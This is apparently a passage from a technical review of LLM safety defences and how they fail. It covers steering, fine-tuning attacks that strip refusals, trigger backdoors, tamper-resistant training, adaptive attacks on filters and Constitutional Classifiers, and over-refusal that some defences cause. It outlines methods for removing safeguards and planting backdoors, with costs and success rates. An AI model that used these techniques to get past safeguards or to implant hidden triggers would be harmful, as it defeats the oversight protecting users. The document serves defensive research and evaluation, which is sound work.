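The table applies both formulas to a model that gives a good response 25% of the time and answers 80% of unrelated questions correctly. It uses *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.054, which are at the low end of the values that fit Llama 2 13B.

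| Size of vector | Good responses, at least | Correct answers, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 75% |
| 5 | 98% | 63% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 38% |

The first step gains far more than it costs, while the last costs a great deal and gains almost nothing.

The tradeoff is worse against a strong jailbreak. If an attack succeeds 99% of the time without steering, a vector of size 2.5 guarantees a good response only 11% of the time. The alignment curve is nearly flat at that end, so the defender has to accept much of the quadratic drop in performance before alignment improves substantially.

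Wolf and colleagues tested the theory by steering the base version of Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist responses, and the safety-trained version towards them. In both cases alignment followed the predicted S-shaped curve, and a vector of size 2.5 was enough to change the sign of *B*. The probability of correct answers to general knowledge questions fell roughly in proportion to the square of the vector's size, and programming ability was also highest near zero steering.

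They also argue that a large enough vector guarantees a good response to any attack, and that no prompt can do this. The guarantee holds only if the vector still separates good from bad responses during an attack, and an attacker would try to find a prompt for which it doesn't. A vector large enough to overcome a strong attack could also leave the model of little use.

### Steering as a defence

One way to reduce steering's side effects is to fine-tune the model first. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Steering Without Side Effects* with a method called KL-then-steer, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary questions while adding various steering vectors, training it to match the output of the original model without the vectors. They then steered the fine-tuned model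 towards harmlessness. They expected the vector to still work on jailbreaks, because jailbreaks look unlike the training questions.

The table compares this method with ordinary steering and with DPO fine-tuning for harmlessness. In the prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. The last column shows a conversation score out of 10.

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak prompts | Prefill attack | Conversation |
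| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| DPO | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer with DPO | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

KL-then-steer gave the same protection with fewer side effects, but the protection was small. DPO alone worked better against jailbreak prompts, and combining the two methods helped only slightly more. The paper's summary says the combination prevents 44% of jailbreaks, but the attack success rate fell from 20.3% to 13.5%, which is a reduction of only a third. Stickland and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't bring attack success close to zero, and they recommend using steering in addition to fine-tuning.

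Steering only the requests that a classifier marked as unsafe preserved much more of the model's usefulness than steering every request, but gave slightly less protection. With a good enough classifier, the original model did about as well as the specially trained one.

AdaSteer goes further and sets the strength separately for each request. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, use two vectors, one that pushes towards refusal and one that pushes towards answering:

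*h*′ = *h* + *λ*ᵣ*v*ᵣ + *λ*꜀*v*꜀.

Two fitted formulas set the vectors' strengths, *λ*ᵣ and *λ*꜀, from the position of the request's activation. The first vector pushes harder towards refusal the further the activation lies from the region where the model refuses. Harmless requests can also lie far from that region, so the software measures how harmful each request looks, and the second vector pushes those that look harmless back towards an answer.

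The table shows the average success of seven jailbreaks and the share of harmless requests that look suspicious which the model answered, before and after the defence. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the defended model's answers to ordinary questions over the original model's. A value of 50% means no difference.

| Model | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | Preferred answers |
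| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 55.4% → 8.1% | 94.4% → 97.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 58.6% → 8.3% | 95.0% → 91.1% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 69.7% → 14.1% | 86.3% → 92.8% | 48.3% |

The starting figure for Llama is the average of the seven published results, because the average printed in the paper doesn't match them.

These gains are much larger than KL-then-steer's and come with almost no side effects, although the two studies used different models and attacks. The second vector keeps the side effects small. Without it, Llama resisted attacks just as well but answered only 74% of the harmless requests. However, the defence raised GCG's success rate on Gemma from 10% to 14%. Zhao and colleagues also tuned the formulas on a small set of jailbreaks, separate from the test data, so the formulas might set the wrong steering strength for a very different kind of attack.

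ASGuard repairs a known weakness in some models, which refuse a harmful request but answer it when the user rewords it in the past tense, as if asking about history. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, identified the attention heads that were active when this rewording worked. They learned a set of multipliers to scale the output of those heads, fine-tuned the model to refuse while the scaling was in place, and then removed the scaling. Unlike ordinary steering, the method requires no intervention on activations when the finished model runs.

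| Model | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% | 68.2% → 68.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% | 74.2% → 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% | 72.2% → 72.2% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% | 60.5% → 60.6% |

The model kept its general knowledge but lost much of its usefulness, because it refused two-thirds of difficult harmless requests. Park and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a good balance between safety and usefulness. Their stronger version of plain fine-tuning stopped every past-tense attack on Qwen but made the model refuse 98.5% of the harmless requests. These requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so over-refusal would be lower in everyday use.

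### Who can steer a model

With an open-weight model, attackers can steer too, and they act after the developer has released it. A developer could distribute the model with software that steers it towards refusal, but users can delete that software and run their own. Fine-tuning at least puts the protection into the weights, and developers can also train a model to keep refusing when someone disturbs its activations.

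With a closed model, only the provider can steer. An outside attacker can't subtract the refusal direction or project it out, but can still suppress it through the prompt. The provider can also choose the steering strength for each request and change the vectors without retraining the model.

A provider that offers steering to customers gives up some of this advantage. Withholding a vector for complying with harmful requests would not be enough, because Li and colleagues found in their tests that steering toward ordinary traits such as openness could also weaken refusal. The provider could check in advance how similar each vector is to the refusal direction, but removing the part of the vector that lies along that direction would leave most of the risk. It would be safer to test the steered model against jailbreaks at every strength customers can select, and in combination with any other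 vectors on offer.

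## Fine-tuning that removes or builds in safety

A steering vector works only while the software that adds it is running. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects last and pass to every copy of the model. Developers use fine-tuning to train a model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who can fine-tune the finished model can use the same procedure to remove those refusals.

### The same updates with different data

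Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss

L(*θ*) = −Σ ln *p*_θ(*a*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ),

where *θ* stands for the model's weights, *u*ᵢ is a request and *a*ᵢ is the reply the model should learn. Each update moves the weights a small distance against the gradient:

*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇L(*θ*).

A developer pairs harmful requests with refusals. An attacker pairs them with answers, and nothing else in the procedure has to change.

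In DPO the two sides begin as exact opposites. For a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻, DPO calculates the margin

*m* = ln[*p*_θ(*y*⁺)/*p*_θ(*y*⁻)] − ln[*p*₀(*y*⁺)/*p*₀(*y*⁻)],

where *p*₀ is the model before training. It then minimises −ln σ(*βm*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) and *β* is a constant. Swapping the two replies turns *m* into −*m*. Since *m* starts at zero, an attacker's first update on a pair is the exact reverse of the developer's.

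Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how little data an attacker needs. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with answers, for less than $0.20. The share of test requests that produced a fully harmful reply rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. On Llama 2 7B, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0% in five updates, and fifty examples raised it to 80.3%.

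Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. Ten innocuous examples that taught GPT-3.5 to adopt an obedient persona raised its rate of harmful responses to 87.3%. Alpaca, a popular dataset of ordinary instructions, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%, so a customer can weaken refusals without meaning to.

In the same experiments, attack and defence can be compared by the number of training examples each uses. Training on 100 harmful examples gave a compliance rate of 91.8%. When the researchers mixed in refusals, ten lowered the rate to 72.1%, fifty to 26.4% and a hundred to 23.0%. With 100 of each, the model still complied more than ten times as often as it had originally.

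### Attacks through fine-tuning services

Providers have since tightened their checks. According to *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025), OpenAI rejected an entire training job if it flagged a single example as harmful, and it audited models after training.

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, even though OpenAI's service and the Amazon service that offered Claude 3 Haiku screened training data. Google's service did not. The researchers hid harmful examples among many harmless ones and added a jailbreak to each harmful request, so the model learned to comply with harmful requests that contained it. With the most effective version of the attack, nearly every model scored close to 1 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. A fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average,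 and most of the OpenAI models they tested kept their general knowledge.

Jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also worked better in this kind of training. This suggests that prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses. However, only a few of the jailbreaks had much effect as prompts, and the correlation depends on those few.

Screening for harmful content can't catch a fine-tuning attack whose data contains none. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) used DPO on ten pairs of replies to harmless questions to train models to prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. A legitimate customer who wanted to reduce over-refusal might submit the same data. The attack success rate rose from about 7% to 70.2% on GPT-4.1 and from about 12% to 59.1% on GPT-4o, at a cost of $1.70 per model. Of five language models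 that audited the data for malicious intent, four flagged nothing and the fifth flagged 8%.

The margin formula helps explain the result. The original model already gave the helpful answers, so training could widen the margin mainly by making refusals less likely. On Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests also became less likely, although the training data contained no such requests. When the researchers replaced the rejected refusals with other rejected text, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o reached only 21.0%.

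They also tested a realistic case of accidental damage by training Llama 3.1 on harmless XSTest questions it had wrongly refused. Over-refusal fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, as intended, but the attack success rate rose from 11.3% to 87.3%.

GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family were the only OpenAI models that supported this kind of training in April 2026, and they are well behind the company's newest models. OpenAI is also closing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, which gives no reason for the closure, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

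### Why removal takes so little training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* found that models return quickly to behaviour they learned in pre-training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer a more specific explanation, which is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is

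*p*(*h* | *x*) = *p*(opening of *h* | *x*) × *p*(rest of *h* | *x*, opening).

Suppose a base model begins by agreeing 90% of the time, and then gives a harmful answer in 80% of those cases. Training that cuts the rate of agreement to 0.1% but doesn't change the 80% reduces harmful answers from 72% to 0.08%. Because the model is still as likely to give a harmful answer once it has agreed, anything that restores the agreeable opening also restores almost all of the harm.

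Several results support this account. When the researchers forced the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, to begin its replies with an apology and a refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Safety-trained models differed from their base versions mostly in how they predicted the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the predictions of those tokens most. It raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

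Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop and refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't start them partway through such an answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the later tokens that training would penalise.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 of those unnatural examples, each containing a harmful request, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also included ordinary instructions in the training data.

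| Attack | Original model | After the extra training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker writes the first 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker writes the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness, and it held up better when customers fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke it.

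For that threat they proposed a different training rule, which a provider could impose on its customers. It multiplies the gradient for the token at position *t* by

*w*ₜ = 2σ(*β*ₜ[ln *p*₀ − ln *p*_θ]),

where *p*₀ and *p*_θ are the token's probabilities before fine-tuning and now. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes likelier than it was. They set *β*ₜ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for everything after them. Once training has made a token 2.7 times as likely, its weight is therefore 0.24 near the start of the reply but still 0.95 later on. The customer can teach the model new content but can't easily change how it begins.

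With this rule, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 4.6% of the time after training on 100 harmful examples, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For legitimate customers, fine-tuning worked nearly as well as usual on two of three tasks, but on school mathematics it raised Llama's score to 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

Later work also supports the account. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, and the resulting models were harder to jailbreak by writing the start of the reply for them.

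Other attacks show that the opening of a response isn't the only weak point. Yoon and colleagues describe one that uses harmless data to train a model to begin with a refusal and then answer anyway. A rule that protects the first five tokens would do little against this attack, because it relies on the model opening with a refusal.

The account also concerns only what a model writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that open an assistant turn into partly written harmful answers and examined the activations at those markers. The longer the answer had run, the more clearly these activations separated harmful from harmless text. The model therefore still represents harm internally well beyond the point where its refusals usually stop, and a defence could use that representation.

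### A trigger that brings refusals back

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns to show only when its input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. Qi and colleagues planted one in GPT-3.5 in 2023 by fine-tuning it on a mix of harmful examples with a trigger and refusals without it. The model then gave harmful replies to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 4.2% of requests without it. A provider that audited the model using only requests without the trigger would probably have passed it.

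Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, used a backdoor as a defense. The provider chooses a secret trigger of 150 random tokens, puts it before a few refusals, and adds these to the customer's training data. Training then ties refusal to the trigger. Once the model is in use, the provider silently adds the trigger to every request.

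The test used 100 harmful examples from the customer and only 11 refusals from the provider. The table shows attack success rates, measured by refusal-string matching.

| Model | Before the attack | No defence | 11 plain refusals | 11 refusals with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 3.3% | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |

GPT-4's harmfulness ratings of the replies ranked the methods in the same order. The trigger did not clearly reduce general ability. When the provider left the trigger out after training, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 26.2% of the time, so most of the benefit over plain refusals came from the trigger. The harmful examples may even help the defender, because none of them contains the trigger and the contrast makes the trigger easier to learn.

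In a more realistic test, the customer's data combined 100 harmful examples with 1,000 ordinary ones. When the ordinary task was summarising dialogues, the trigger lowered the attack's success rate from 72.0% to 10.6%, compared with 22.6% for plain refusals. With the trigger, the summaries were nearly as good as before.

The method depends on the customer not learning the trigger, which is one reason for using random tokens instead of a readable sentence.

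Attackers' backdoors have improved too. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) argues that older backdoors are easy to remove because the triggered response differs from a normal refusal starting with the first word. When triggered, its backdoored model opens with the usual refusal and then complies. The attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on average and remained effective against every defence in the study.

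### Repairing a model afterwards

A provider can also fine-tune the model again after the customer's training. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that after models were trained on a database task mixed with 100 harmful examples, one round of training on a single refusal returned the attack success rate to its original level without reducing performance on the database task. The number of harmful examples in the earlier training made no difference.

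This result contrasts sharply with the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5, in which a hundred refusals couldn't fully offset a hundred harmful examples. The models, the choice of refusals and the order of training all differed. In 2023 the model saw both kinds of example together, while here the refusal came last. Refusals in a prompt also worked far better when they came last. If order is the main reason for the difference, easy repair doesn't give the defender a special advantage, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model again can undo the repair just as easily.

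*HyperSafe* (2026) measures how fine-tuning has changed a model's activations and generates a small classifier for that model, without changing the customer's weights. Requests that the classifier flags as harmful get a refusal, and the model answers the rest. On versions of Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B that had not been used to build the system, the rate of harmful replies fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and accuracy on the customer's task stayed within one percentage point on average.

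### Training against simulated tampering

Developers of open-weight models can't repair them after release, so some try to build in refusals that survive further training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two such methods in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) includes the attack in the training. The software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for several steps on harmful data, and measures how strongly the damaged copy still prefers refusals. It then adjusts the original weights to improve that result:

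minimise over *θ*: average over attacks of L_refuse(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*L_retain(*θ*).

L_retain keeps the model close to its normal behaviour on harmless text, and *λ* sets the weight of this term. As with optimised defensive prompts, the protection depends on how well the simulated attacker represents the real one.

The other method, SEAM, is meant to make an attack destroy the model's usefulness. It trains the weights until the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for ordinary ones, so an update that improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse.

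Kuo and colleagues attacked both without fine-tuning, by projecting the refusal direction out of the weights. The table shows the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B before and after the projection. BeaverTails is another set of harmful requests.

| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% |

These figures overstate the attack's strength because the attacker tried 96 variants on each request and needed only one to work. With a single variant, chosen in advance using other requests, success on AdvBench was still 84% against SEAM but only 30% against TAR. TAR's advantage is harder to judge on HarmBench because the paper reports the result of the full search as 33% in one place and 77% in another. Adding refusal-direction removal to the simulated attacks reduced success by 10% to 20%.

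The attack works because neither method removes what the model knows, so the attacker only has to stop it refusing.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) was a broader test of nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. Five were defended versions of Llama 3 8B, as released by their developers. One of these used TAR, and two others had been trained to withstand disturbances of their internal activations, including removal of the refusal direction. For each attack and model, the researchers tried 40 training settings and discarded any result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth.

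At least one attack on each of the 21 models raised its harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while in outside tests the best defences lasted only several hundred. Developers seem to test their own defences with badly tuned attacks.

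### Leaving less to recover

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering pre-training data as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. Fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge that a model never had, so an attacker would have to supply the missing material and teach it to the model, which should take far more data than ten examples.

A model can keep much of a dangerous skill after its developer filters the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

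Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. This is probably because exploiting a flaw requires a lot of general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Filtering should remove more of a dangerous skill that depends on specialised facts found in few documents.

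The comparison doesn't measure resistance to tampering, because Moonshot tested the model as released. Testing whether the cuts last would require fine-tuning the model on the missing material and measuring how quickly the 9.5-point gap closes. An attacker might instead use DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

Refusals had offered little protection in this area anyway. When British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits, according to results published by NIST, the US standards agency.

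### Hosted models and open weights

A provider that fine-tunes models on its own servers has several chances to stop an attack. It can screen the customer's data, add refusals, limit changes to the opening tokens, test the result and filter the replies. If these measures fail, it can withdraw the model.

Layered defenses don't guarantee safety. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on GPT-4 that encoded harmful training data to disguise it. The attack got past data screening, added safety examples, tests after training and an output filter. Murphy and colleagues advise companies to assume that whenever they release a model customers can fine-tune, they also release its "evil twin", which has the same abilities but no safeguards.

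When a model's weights are open, anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, and the developer can't intervene afterward. They can use the ordinary loss instead of the constrained one, leave out the secret trigger, and skip the repair and the classifier. The only remaining defenses are those the developer applied before release, namely tamper-resistant training and data filtering, and the holder can privately test any number of attacks on either one.

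## What happens when the attacker knows the defence

An attacker without a model's weights has to test attacks on the provider's servers, but can still search for a way around the defence, because it was fixed first.

Researchers evaluate defences in two ways. In a static evaluation, they run a fixed list of attacks that ignore the defence. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence or can watch how it responds, and changes the attack to suit. If *S*(*a*, *d*) is the success rate of attack *a* against defence *d*, the two tests look for

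static: max of *S*(*a*, *d*) over the attacks on the list

adaptive: max of *S*(*a*, *d*) over every possible attack.

The second figure can't be lower than the first. It can be much higher, because a developer who tunes *d* against the list may lower only the first figure. Example refusals and DefensiveTokens both lost much of their effect this way.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) introduces a defence that rewrites prompts before the model processes them. The paper distinguishes attackers who are unaware of any defence, those who know that one exists, and those who know the exact rewriting rule. Its experiments cover only the first group, and it claims no robustness against the last. An attacker can also adapt without this knowledge. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), the attacker reads each reply and revises the next attempt, which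 gradually reveals where the defence is weak.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences of four kinds, using attacks adapted to each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The results for filters, one of the four kinds, are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

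| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Marks or repeats trusted text, or adds optimised text | Spotlighting and sandwich, 95% or more; Robust Prompt Optimization, 96–98% |
| Training | Fine-tunes the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | Screens text with a separate detector | PromptGuard, 94%; Protect AI, 90%; Model Armor, 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
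| Secret knowledge | Runs a check that the attacker can't see | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, over 80% |

MELON shows how much a defence can depend on secrecy. It runs an agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, an instruction planted in the data probably caused them. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker who knew exactly how MELON worked succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 76% for one who knew nothing about it.

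The attacks were also of four kinds, all based on existing ideas: gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model keeps revising the best attempts so far, and human attacks from a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and people succeeded in all of them. However, a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, and the best individual who tried all 29 managed 75%. Most single submissions failed, and only about 0.2% worked against the sandwich defence on GPT-5 Mini. The participants didn't know which defences they faced, so they adapted through trial and error alone.

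Nasr and colleagues set no limit in principle on the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to find out whether the defences could fail at all. In practice, the automated search stopped after 800 queries per scenario. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. A patient person with one account could send that many. But the search also received the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service would normally hide, and nobody banned the attacker.

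The results also vary by model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded 100% of the time with no defence and 99% with Spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would overcome this resistance, but they didn't test it. The PIGuard filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that an agent using Gemini completed, from 74% to 39%.

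They also left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted data. Such a defence would stop most of the planted instructions in their scenarios, however they were worded, but it limits what the agent can do.

### Fluent text and filters for gibberish

Some defences fail even against attackers who know nothing about them. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences that examine or alter the user's prompt. They attacked six open-weight models, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreaks in ordinary, fluent language, such as role-play. The jailbreaks were either publicly available or written by the researchers.

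Several of the defences rely on features of computer-optimised suffixes. One measures perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is high for unpredictable text. About 90% of GCG suffixes score above 1,000. Fluent jailbreaks score about the same as harmless prompts or lower, so no threshold could separate the two. The perplexity test flagged none of them in 3,000 records, though these records reuse the same 100 prompts with different models and thresholds, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be.

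| Defence | What it does to the prompt | Average attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks the rest | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masks 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords seven copies and takes a majority vote | 16.0% |
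| Perplexity filter | Looks for improbable text | 11.5% |

Changing a few characters can break an optimised suffix but hardly affects the meaning of a story. Deleting the end of the prompt doesn't help either, because the harmful request runs through the whole text. Erase-and-Check had the same success rate whether it deleted up to 10% or 50% of the prompt. Rewording preserves the prompt's meaning by design, so it also preserves the harmful request.

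Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make models less safe. In their best example, attacks on Phi-4 succeeded 24% of the time without a defence and 38% with SmoothLLM. This is one of 30 comparisons, and its p-value of about 0.03 isn't corrected for the other 29. The attack success rate on Gemma also rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. That filter can block a prompt but can't make a model more willing to answer it, so differences of a few points are probably noise.

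The sixth defence monitors whole conversations for requests that users have split into innocent-looking steps. It flagged only 12.1% of the successful attacks, but 15.1% of the conversations in which no attack succeeded.

### Classifiers outside the model

A filter can do better if it recognises harmful meaning instead of odd wording. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training uses it to generate example requests and replies, which the developers translate, reword and combine with known jailbreaks. They then fine-tune two further models on the examples. One checks each request, and the other scores the reply as it is generated and stops it if the score gets too high.

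Like a filter in an application's ordinary code, this defence has no direct counterpart among attacks. But the classifiers are language models and can make mistakes. An attacker has to find text that misleads them and still gets a useful answer from the guarded model.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bounty programme, a form of adaptive evaluation. Participants knew the system's general design and got feedback on their submissions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and earned $95,000 in total. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that got the model to answer all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful strategies. The best submissions mostly reworded questions until they seemed harmless, or produced very long answers that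 scored well with the automatic grader.

On a sample of prompts from the programme, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the request classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers reduced the success of these attacks far more than safety training did.

The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points over the unguarded model and used 23.7% more compute. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But that version covered only chemical weapons, and a similar system with the prototype's broader rules had a false-refusal rate of about 1.74%. Anthropic has since reported that a participant in a bounty programme found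 one universal jailbreak, presumably in a later round.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two remaining weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across innocent-looking text and have the model reassemble it, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. The new "exchange" classifier reads the reply together with the request. To save computing, a simple classifier first checks the guarded model's internal activations, which the model calculates anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two classifiers' scores.

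The table compares four versions. A serious flaw is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
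| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clear, and Anthropic says the final system needs only about 1% extra computing. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 serious flaws on average, but would still have about a 12% chance of uncovering one or none. Anthropic claims an 87% fall in false refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The fall is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the previous generation.

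Disguising a request also makes the model's answers less useful to the attacker. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one method of disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. This gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

No tester in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported the same pattern more widely. His team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, but the work had become much harder.

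Automation can also make an attack cheap. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that beat both Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to GPT-5. Its only feedback was whether the classifier flagged each query. The attack took 660,000 queries costing $330 against Constitutional Classifiers, and 800,000 costing $210 against the GPT-5 classifier.

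Static tests miss this kind of threat. *AI Security Leaderboard* deliberately excludes attacks that search against the target and combines known techniques at random instead. In July 2026, it put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one would cost at least $14,000. That minimum applies only to attackers who use the same methods. The $330 attack targeted an older system and used accounts exempt from bans, so its cost isn't directly comparable with the $14,000 estimate.

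### A hundred attempts

If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 100 independent attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan that used strong prompt injections. The last column shows what we would expect from the first result if attempts were independent.

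| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance per attempt against half of its targets and no chance against the rest. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on each target would succeed against only about 43% of them.

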